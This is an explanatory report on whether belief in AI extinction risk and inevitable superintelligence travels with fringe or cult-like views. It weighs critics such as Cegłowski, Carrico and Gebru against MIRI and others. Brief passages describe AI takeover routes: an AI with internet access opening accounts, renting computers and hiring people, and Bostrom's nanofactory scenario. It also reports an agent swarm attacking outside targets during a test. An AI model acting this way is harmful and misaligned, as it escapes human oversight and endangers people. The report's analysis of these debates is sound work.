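# Whether belief in AI risk and the inevitability of superintelligence goes with fringe or cult-like views

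## The argument and where it came from

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Some people expect such a system within a few years, and some of them think it may kill everyone. Critics have long pointed out that people who believe this also tend to talk about living forever, copying their minds into computers and settling the galaxy, and that a few have ended up in groups that outsiders call cults. The critics treat this as a reason to distrust the belief. Defenders answer that well-regarded computer scientists share it, and that a claim about machines is true or false regardless of what else its believers think.

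People still share one version of the criticism, a 45-minute talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People".

### Cegłowski's talk

Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists who, while preparing the first atomic test in 1945, asked whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Their analysis found a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust it because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He said machine intelligence also raises a worry about a runaway reaction, but he thought nobody had a comparable understanding of intelligence. Near the end of the talk, he compared the present understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy.

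Before criticizing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he restated its argument in six steps. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what a brain does. No physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would run at electronic speed, doing in microseconds what takes people hours. Whatever its goals, it would try to become a better AI. If all six are true, a machine that reaches human-level intelligence would no longer need people to design its successor. It would quickly redesign itself until it reached a natural limit, which may be far above human intelligence.

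The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on this danger and published a point-by-point answer, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI is an interested party, but it disputed little in the six steps. It praised Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's case in full and corrected the last step, noting that Bostrom holds that self-improvement would serve many goals, not that every intelligent machine will want it.

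By MIRI's count, Cegłowski then raised eleven objections on the merits and eleven from the outside. Among those on the merits, he argued that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know that it is a quantity one can maximise. He also pointed out that Stephen Hawking, though much cleverer than a cat, could not talk an unwilling one into its carrier. A third objection was that AI's actual successes came from pouring data into fairly simple networks, which have no part that a machine could keep improving to make itself smarter. That objection described the AI of 2016, with Google's new home speaker as the example, so anyone who repeats it today has to show that it applies to current systems.

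He also doubted that winning or losing such an argument proves much. He said many believers are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue nearly anyone. So he distinguished two ways of judging a strange claim. Taking the inside view means testing the claim's own arguments, while taking the outside view means asking how similar claims, or similar claimants, have fared. He illustrated the outside view with robed visitors who come to the door with a flawless argument that a UFO is approaching. In support, he cited an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who had found crackpot histories completely convincing until he read the rebuttals, which convinced him too. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he was too easy to persuade and could not trust his own sense of conviction. Alexander is an odd source for him to cite, because Alexander takes the danger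 from superintelligence very seriously and later helped write one of the best-known forecasts of it.

The outside view comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares AI risk with earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would each end civilisation, which is still here. It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. Cegłowski mostly compared the people who make such claims. The outside-view half of his argument opens with the question "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?"

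Cegłowski then objected that believers become grandiose or begin to behave like the scheming machine they imagine. He also objected that nobody in 2016 could test the theory by experiment. His most relevant objection here is that anyone persuaded by AI risk must also adopt "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs that go with it", a phrase that echoes Hillary Clinton's remark about Donald Trump's supporters the month before. He included nanotechnology, immortality, resurrection of the dead and the colonisation of the galaxy among these beliefs, and called the whole thing a religion.

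The word "must" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, belief in AI risk logically entails the other beliefs, so if they are absurd, AI risk is false. That would be an objection on the merits, which could be assessed without knowing anything about the believers. MIRI denied the entailment, on the grounds that a person can worry about advanced AI and think galactic expansion is a waste of money. On the loose reading, the claim is that people who accept the one idea usually accept the others. Most later critics have meant something like the loose reading.

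### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. It has no agreed definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes the one in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." That definition doesn't require consciousness or godlike powers. Critics sometimes use a more colourful one. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes AGI and superintelligence as "inorganic, sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", a definition that already assumes the likeness to religion.

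In this debate, AI risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe, not harms such as biased software or lost jobs. A timeline is a person's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. The two are separate, but readers easily confuse them, as *AI 2027* shows. The AI Futures Project published this forecast, which Alexander helped write, in April 2025, and in one of its endings an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long attack on such scenarios, the psychologist Steven Pinker notes that 2027 was the forecasters' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were "somewhat longer". Pinker also reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, and has given no date for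 it.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists hopes ranging from indefinitely long lives to a sense of echolocation. The idea is older than computing. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Silicon Valley’s Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, early advocates such as Bernal and Huxley imagined biological changes that might benefit society, while Californian enthusiasts in the last years of the Cold War wanted to perfect their own bodies and minds.

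Two present-day networks, the rationalist community and effective altruism, come up constantly in this argument. The rationalist community grew from the forum LessWrong and *The Sequences*, Yudkowsky's blog series about how to think more clearly, and has worried about AI for most of its existence. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes AI risk over causes such as malaria. The two networks share many members, though many people who fear AI belong to neither.

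### The clustering argument

Critics rarely set their reasoning out in steps. Put in order, it has three premises:

1. People who believe in superintelligence, or fear it, hold other unusual beliefs more often than other people do.
2. The reason lies in how the belief forms or spreads, and not in evidence for it.
3. A belief that forms or spreads in that way deserves less credence.

It follows that an outsider should trust belief in superintelligence less than its arguments alone would suggest. This report calls the whole argument the "clustering argument". Because its conclusion is about how much to trust the belief, it would hold even if some believers turned out to have excellent reasons.

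Testing Premise 1 requires a count and a comparison group, but many critics argue from prominent individuals instead. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker that begins with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality. Horgan, in *The Singularity Cult*, praises the same book for treating superintelligence, immortality and space colonisation as parts of one creed. Yudkowsky does hold these hopes, and he matters more than most. But a founder's opinions are poor evidence of how common those opinions are among people he has influenced, and even weaker evidence about people he hasn't influenced.

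The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because beliefs can go together for good reasons. If someone expects machines to outdo every medical researcher, that expectation gives them reason to expect startling medical advances too. A critic therefore has to propose another cause for the beliefs going together. Dale Carrico, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that disruptive technology already stirs up panic and greed, and that transhumanist ideas feed on both while making complicated developments look simple, in a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious-studies scholar Geraci attributes belief in transcendent computers and uploaded minds to the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought that pervades Western culture. Both claims are causal, and a resemblance between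 two sets of ideas is not enough to establish either.

Premise 3 concerns the theory of knowledge. Everyone in the dispute admits that a belief with a disreputable origin may still be true. The critics' better point is that people who cannot check an argument themselves have to rely on those who say they have, so it matters how those people became convinced.

The first of defenders' two main replies is that mainstream researchers believe it too. MIRI named ten people whose standing in the field is hard to question, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton. If people come to take superintelligence seriously through a career in computer science, without the associated fringe beliefs, premise 1 looks weaker and premise 2 looks incomplete. But MIRI picked the names, so the list shows only that such people exist, and it doesn't include what each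 of them thinks. Hinton, at least, has since made his views clear. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate of more than 10 per cent for human extinction by AI within a decade was "not unreasonable". Philip Ball recounts this in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he criticises journalists for hardly asking where such beliefs come from but concedes that Hinton is no "mere foot soldier".

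A critic could still argue that a cult has recruited the experts, and treat their agreement as further evidence of its influence. To support this, the critic would have to show that the experts adopted the belief from the community rather than reaching it through their own work, which brings the dispute back to premise 2.

The other reply disputes premise 3, arguing that the people and views associated with a belief are weak evidence about whether it is true. MIRI and Cegłowski both gave appearances some weight, but disagreed about how much. MIRI thought a crankish appearance should lower a listener's confidence somewhat, but should count for little once the listener has heard the arguments. Cegłowski thought listeners should be wary of the arguments themselves.

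### From "Robot Cultists" to the autumn of 2026

By 2016, Carrico had been criticising "superlative" technology talk on his blog, Amor Mundi, for years. The comments under his 2007 post *The Superlative Summary* contain nearly the whole dispute, including rough versions of both replies that MIRI made in 2016. An anonymous defender of belief in a technological Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, summarised Carrico as calling believers "religious cultists". He granted that the comparison had some merit, but said that similar motives lead people to both homeopathy and antibiotics, so one has to look at the substance. A reader signing as jimf replied that nobody inside the movement was examining the substance impartially, "because of the cultism", and quoted a definition of a cult as a group with an unchallengeable leader. The defender listed Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the inventor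 Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, among others, and said he could not find a single guru among them.

Carrico was calling his opponents "Robot Cultists" by 2009, in Amor Mundi's *achievement of superlative futurology*. His deeper objection was that superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance are not the sort of thing that anyone achieves. In an academic version of the argument, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he accused futurists of turning progress, which people fight over politically, into a destiny that simply arrives. This is an early form of the complaint about inevitability. A fellow critic of transhumanism objected to the label, writing in The New Atlantis that the cult comparison was mostly wrong and that repeating it made Carrico sound as insular as his targets.

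Since then the charge has come from people who agree on little else. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published an essay in favour of the technology. Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes him on a "cult" of AI-risk believers that had drawn in "some actual industry experts" and rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had funded effective altruism. The same year the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who come from AI ethics and distrust the industry, coined the acronym TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's institute, expands it as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres hold that this bundle of ideologies drives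 the pursuit of AGI.

The people Andreessen calls cultists want to restrain AI. Maréchal, who builds on Gebru and Torres, means chiefly the billionaires who are building it, especially Elon Musk. The two accusations overlap in the rationalist and effective altruist networks, but otherwise they concern different people with opposite aims, so they are not independent evidence of the same fact.

Insiders have made a narrower charge. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, reports that it has hosted "perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs" and that two of them had dealings with demons. The report carries weight because a member has little to gain from making it. Brennan also wrote the attack on the TESCREAL label, and evidently sees no contradiction between rejecting that label and acknowledging that these groups existed.

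On 1 June 2026, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, thoughtpeddler (2026), reposted Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence*. The next day, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarised it for a wider audience, without suggesting that the ten-year-old talk was out of date.

Then on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and whose estimate Hinton defended on *Newsnight*, said that Coxon was right. Eight days after the resignation, the programmer Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, applied the outside argument to the warning. He argued that the public has to understand the subculture the warning comes from in order to weigh it, and described that subculture's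 rituals, workshops and splinter groups. Cegłowski had been telling programmers not to let a philosopher's book frighten them, whereas Duncan had to explain why a warning from a leading AI company's staff should carry less weight because of the circles they move in, even though Coxon had spent the previous three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

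## Four separate beliefs about superintelligence

Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone and that this could happen by the end of the decade. Critics usually attribute two more claims to people like Coxon, that superintelligence is possible and that nobody can prevent it. These are four separate beliefs about superintelligence, that it is possible, near, inevitable and dangerous, and many people accept some of them and reject others.

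The belief that superintelligence is possible comes first, because an impossible machine can't be near or inevitable. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for strong AI*, also begins his six nested questions about superintelligent machines with whether anyone can build one. The other three beliefs don't depend on each other in that way.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, expects superintelligence soon and thinks it inevitable, but he welcomes it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, reports his prediction that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He expects people to merge with AI by 2045 and multiply their intelligence a billionfold, which is his version of the Singularity.

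Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are nearly his opposites. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states their thesis, but they decline to say when anyone will build superintelligence. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they point out that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have added that the first one would be ready in six years. Their claim is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on when that happens.

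In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord says AI self-improvement is uniquely dangerous in four ways but "might not even work". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes others in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* who think an AI would never do anything dangerous unprompted because, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has no source for such an impulse. He says in a note that, as he understands it, the AI researcher Yann LeCun is one of them.

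Believing that superintelligence is coming is different from believing that it is inevitable. In her first LessWrong post, *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy wrote that she was convinced it was coming but not that it was inevitable. She asked, "Can't people decide simply not to build AGI/ASI?" and half expected someone to delete the post.

### What "inevitable" means

The answer to Amy depends on how strong a claim she had in mind. The strong form is that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does. Kurzweil takes his "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress, as proof of this. Followers of effective accelerationism, a recent Silicon Valley ideology, derive the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes their manifesto on the economic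 engine behind technology: "This engine cannot be stopped." But the second law, that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, would hold with or without AGI, so it gives their conclusion little support.

The weaker form is that superintelligence will come if civilisation and research continue. Bostrom (2009) gave the general version in *The Future of Humanity* and called it the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposed that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour affects which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if you pour for long enough.

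The strong form is that superintelligence is almost certain to arrive whatever people choose to do, while the conditional form is only that it is almost certain to arrive if research in general continues. Even the conditional form requires superintelligence to be possible. The conjecture also doesn't include a date, and Bostrom added that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

Bostrom named two ways in which his conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research elsewhere continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Bostrom doubts such cases because, as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is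 enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a ban, since enforcement would get harder every decade. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, another page on their book's website, they ask for a global ban lasting "a long period of time", and they call the time it would gain "ultimately finite". Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's conjecture and still campaign for a ban, because a delay of fifty years matters a great deal to the people alive during it.

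### Competition, rivalry and past trends

Amodei's January essay gives a particularly full version of the arguments that nobody can stop AI. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He has an interest in the conclusion, since a company can more easily justify building a dangerous technology if somebody else would have built it anyway.

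His economic argument is that if one company holds back, others will build the technology nearly as fast, because it is worth trillions of dollars a year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. This explains well why a single company can't stop AI. But it gives no reason to think that governments can't, because a law that binds all the companies changes what each one gains by carrying on.

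That is why the case depends so heavily on military rivalry. Amodei argued in January that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. Later events gave him some support. When he proposed a slower pace in September, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Alberto reports both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concludes, "So I guess it ain't happening." By November, though, Amodei was applauding White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. The two governments were willing to discuss AI accidents, although a hotline doesn't slow development.

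Amodei's position also contains a tension. He wants democracies to deny autocracies the chips they need, which he thinks could hold them back for a few years, until they learn to make their own. If chips are enough of a bottleneck for that to work, inspectors may also be able to monitor them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, where they suggest kill switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres. They admit that kill switches wouldn't solve the problem alone. The main disagreement is about how long control over chips would last and whether rival states would submit to it.

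The argument from past trends doesn't concern anyone's motives. A Brookings article summarizes the version that the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In this version, AI systems improve as developers add training data, parameters and computing power, as algorithms become more efficient, and as further techniques release abilities that a model already has. Amodei, who helped document these trends, writes that if exponential improvement continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he adds that this "is not certain".

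The trends are decent evidence that superintelligence is near but much weaker evidence that it is inevitable, because people buy the inputs and can stop buying them. Ord's list of fourteen ways people go wrong about AGI includes "Assuming inputs keep scaling at the same rate" and forecasting what could happen instead of what will. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) go further and treat the whole dispute over whether AGI will transform society as a subjective, philosophical disagreement about the history of technology. That seems too strong for questions of timing, which measured performance can partly settle. It fits inevitability better, because no benchmark score could show that people were unable to stop.

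### Technologies that people held back

People who reject the claim that superintelligence is inevitable usually point to restrictions on other technologies. In a version of his essay that The Guardian published in July 2025, Lovely recalled that biologists in the 1970s first banned and then regulated experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Nobody has cloned a human being, though the technique has existed for over a decade, and the only scientist to genetically engineer humans went to prison. Yudkowsky and Soares add that private companies can't enrich uranium for nuclear fission without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. They also cite rules on medicines, housing and hairdressers, most of which they consider far too strict. They think it would be absurd to slow down medicine but not the one technology they believe would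 kill everybody.

*The history, epistemology, and strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on a longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons. It notes that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable, so the feeling that nobody can stop a technology has been wrong before. It is hard to tell how often, because a list of successful restraints leaves out the cases in which restraint failed.

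The examples also support different conclusions. Recombinant DNA was delayed and then used under regulation, which supports slowing AI down more than it supports a lasting ban. Fission, unlike human cloning, offered both a fortune and a military advantage, which makes it Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest precedent for controlling a valuable technology. But several states built the bomb, and governments restricted only who else could have it. That much control wouldn't be enough for superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that even one builder anywhere is too many. History counts heavily against the strong form of inevitability, but there is not yet a close parallel to the ban they want.

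Another objection is that people who call AI inevitable help to make it so. *The AGI Mythology*, from AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies constantly describe AGI as months or weeks away, and that this promise skews debates about what AI is already doing to society. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, writes that such narratives "leave us disempowered, unable to see the alternative paths ahead". The objection is plausible, since a government that expects its rival to get there first has a reason to race, and an official who thinks no rule can work won't bother to write one. Neither AI Now nor Aguirre measures the size of the effect, and companies would still compete if everyone stopped calling AI inevitable. But if the objection is even partly right, the strong form of the inevitability claim is wrong, because the arrival of superintelligence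 depends partly on what people say and do.

### The people trying to stop it

Many of the people who fear superintelligence most are campaigning hard against it, which they would have little reason to do if they thought it was inevitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the longest halt, but a fairly narrow one. They would keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars and allow supervised use of AI in medicine. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, finds three explicit premises in their book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. These premises do not include the claim that someone will build a superintelligence.

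Critics who call Yudkowsky a fatalist have some evidence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem (giving AI the goals its makers intend), "or even try very hard". That despair about people is hard to reconcile with a belief that they will agree on a worldwide ban, yet three years later he was asking them to do so. One sympathetic reader, in a *Book Review* on an online forum, called the book "a message of hope".

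In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI, published a milder demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Signatories don't have to believe that superintelligence is near or certain to be fatal. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right. It described them as the broadest group ever to sign such a letter, a claim that deserves some caution because the Center campaigns on the same issue. Still, the range of signatories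 counts against the view that fear of superintelligence belongs to a single subculture.

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published the next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi argues for asking early because "it will be too late" unless people lay the groundwork in advance. The signatories evidently think people can influence the speed of AI, since they are asking for tools to slow it down.

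Amodei joined them in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, during a test in July. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. His view on speed had changed since January, when he called "even substantially slowing" AI untenable and saw room only for "a slight moderation". He still opposed stopping or pausing AI, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, but he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

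Yudkowsky and Amodei both fear advanced AI, but they disagree about whether people can avoid building superintelligence and whether they could survive it. Yudkowsky thinks people can avoid building it, but that if they build it by anything like present methods, they will almost certainly die. Amodei thinks somebody will build it, and that with enough care it needn't be a disaster. He rejects the view that AI turning against people is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and says the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments.

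Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to classify. According to Lockwood's notes on such predictions, Altman said in September 2024 that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, and in 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term". More recently he said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Lovely accused him in 2025 of treating technological progress as a fact of nature. But after the Hugging Face attack Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he backed Amodei's proposal.

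| | Possible? | Near? | Inevitable? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as reported in *Machines of Loving Grace* | Yes | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity by 2045 | Yes, in the strong form | Emphasises the gains |
| Amodei | Yes | Perhaps 1–2 years from January 2026, possibly much longer | "Probably"; people can change the pace | Yes, but avoidable |
| Altman, as reported by Lockwood and Axios | Yes | Yes, with shifting dates and terms | Wants the option of slowing down | Society needs time to prepare |
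| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Decline to give a date | No; governments can ban it | Almost certainly fatal |
| Ord, in his interview with Wiblin | Self-improvement may not work | Warns against relying on single dates | No; a ban is possible | Yes |
| Bostrom | Yes | The conjecture has no date | Only if research continues | Yes, in his 2014 book |

### Which beliefs each critic is attacking

Carrico's complaint that futurists treat progress as destiny is aimed at people who think superintelligence is both inevitable and good. It fits Kurzweil and the effective accelerationists very well, but not the Future of Life Institute's signatories, who treat whether to build superintelligence as a political decision, as Carrico wanted people to do.

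Andreessen criticizes nearly the opposite group. The people he calls a "cult" think AI is dangerous and want the state to restrain it. He can call them that while agreeing with them that very capable AI is possible and close.

Gebru, Torres and Maréchal are mainly concerned with the people building AGI, so the beliefs that matter most to their case are that AGI is near and that someone is bound to build it. Whether a builder expects paradise or extinction matters less, since either can be a reason to build it first. This criticism fits Altman and Amodei better than Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it. Yet critics find much of their evidence of strange beliefs in Yudkowsky's community.

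Cegłowski attacked the claims that a runaway superintelligence is possible and that it would be dangerous. His objections would apply equally to someone who expected it in three hundred years. Duncan was responding to a warning that gave a date, so how soon superintelligence might arrive matters far more to his argument. Premise 1 of the clustering argument is that believers hold other unusual beliefs more often than other people do. A critic who defends it therefore has to specify which believers. We can learn very little from evidence about Kurzweil's admirers about Amy, who only thought that superintelligence was coming and wanted to know why nobody could stop it.

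Amodei has made a version of the charge himself. In his January essay he warned against "doomerism", which for him includes both the belief that doom is inevitable and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Near the end of the same essay he made the kind of claim Carrico described, writing that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or arguably from when people learned to control fire.

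## Why the beliefs occur together

People who take superintelligence seriously may hold other unusual beliefs because those beliefs follow from it. If so, anyone who reasoned carefully from the same starting point would reach several of them, and finding them together would not be suspicious. Or the beliefs may occur together because a fairly small group of people passed them to one another on the same mailing lists and at the same conferences. The clustering argument relies on this social explanation, since its premise 2 is that the beliefs occur together because of how the belief in question forms or spreads, not because of evidence for it.

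### What follows from superintelligence

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski derived his "basket" of beliefs from superintelligence quickly and partly for laughs. Written out in full, each derivation needs extra premises, and some need many.

He began with molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. He said any superintelligence worth the name could create them, and that they would end material scarcity. To conclude this, one has to assume that physics and chemistry permit such general-purpose machines, since no amount of intelligence can build what they forbid. One also has to assume that the main obstacle is design, which a better mind could do faster, rather than slow experiments, which it might still have to wait for.

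The case for AI risk doesn't depend on nanotechnology, although its best-known advocates have used it in their arguments. Cegłowski quotes a scenario of Bostrom's in which hidden nanofactories release nerve gas from every square metre of the globe. MIRI described a more ordinary route, in which an AI with an internet connection opens an email account, trades stocks, rents computers and hires people to do physical work. All of that was possible in 2016. Anyone who rejects nanotechnology should lower their estimate of the danger only as far as it depended on nanotechnology, rather than dismiss the whole subject.

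Cegłowski next listed four ways superintelligence could offer immortality. An AI could invent medicine that keeps the body young. It could scan brains, including frozen ones, and run them on a computer. It could reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories. Or, if everyone lives in a simulation, somebody could persuade whoever runs it to restore a backup.

The medical route requires the fewest assumptions. Ageing has to be a biological process that treatment can stop, and thinking has to be the bottleneck in finding that treatment, although a trial of a drug for living to 150 would take a long time however intelligent its designers were. Uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, requires a scanner that captures everything that matters in a brain. It also requires the copy to be the same person, which is a claim about personal identity. Someone can be certain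 that superintelligence is coming and still think an upload would be a different person with their memories.

Belief in resurrection also requires assuming that enough information about the dead person survives. Cegłowski imagined nanomachines that read his memories of his father and build a simulation that would "always be disappointed in me". Such a simulation would reproduce a son's impressions of his father but lack whatever the son never knew.

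The first three routes also require an AI that does what people want. Cegłowski noted this himself when he wrote that nobody dies if the superintelligence is friendly. So immortality doesn't follow from AI risk, and the two partly exclude each other. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about present methods, a superintelligence built with them won't make anyone immortal.

Cegłowski admitted that he had never understood why transhumanists insist on colonising the galaxy. There are two reasons. The first is that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so an AI with such a goal might spread outwards if interstellar travel is practical. The second is moral. Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper gives Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future digital people. If such people would be conscious, and if creating happy lives is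 good in proportion to their number, then failing to settle the galaxy would be an enormous loss.

A person can reject all of this and still worry about AI, because the deaths of eight billion people would be bad enough. The large numbers matter to the further claim that reducing AI risk is worth more than nearly anything else one could do. Cegłowski complained that believers reach that conclusion by multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and don't think the danger is tiny, and that no significant number of them have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance.

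### The simulation argument

The last of these beliefs is the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. Cegłowski explained it with a story in which a historian living after the Singularity simulates the Second World War to find out what would have happened if Hitler had captured Moscow. The simulation's people are conscious, so the university's ethics board won't let the historian turn it off. The simulated people eventually build computers and start simulations of their own. Simulated worlds come to outnumber the real one, so we probably live in one of them.

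Bostrom's original argument, in his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, has a more cautious conclusion. He argued that at least one of these three statements is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they become "posthuman", that is, before they have the computing power to simulate their ancestors in full.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of such simulations.
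3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs. If every history, real or simulated, contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is *fN* / (*fN* + 1). Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage, but each one that does runs a million simulations. Then *fN* is 1,000, and about 99.9 per cent of such people are simulated. The simulated fraction is small only if *fN* is small, which means that either very few civilisations reach the posthuman stage or those that do run very few simulations.

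To reach statement 3, one has to reject the other two and assume that a computer can produce conscious experience. One also has to assume that someone with no special information should treat themselves as a random member of the group. Bostrom didn't claim to know which statement was true and suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three. According to Cegłowski, Elon Musk puts the odds at a billion to one against our living in the real world.

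The case for AI risk doesn't depend on any of this. A machine only has to be competent to be dangerous, whether or not it or anything running on it is conscious. A pessimist about AI even has some reason to prefer statement 1, because a technology that usually destroys its makers would explain why few civilisations get to simulate their past (unless the machines that replace them do the simulating). In MIRI's reply, someone who worked on AI risk calls the simulation hypothesis "deeply questionable", partly because a universe in which space and time look continuous, or nearly so, would take an impractical amount of memory to simulate.

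### How good is MIRI's answer?

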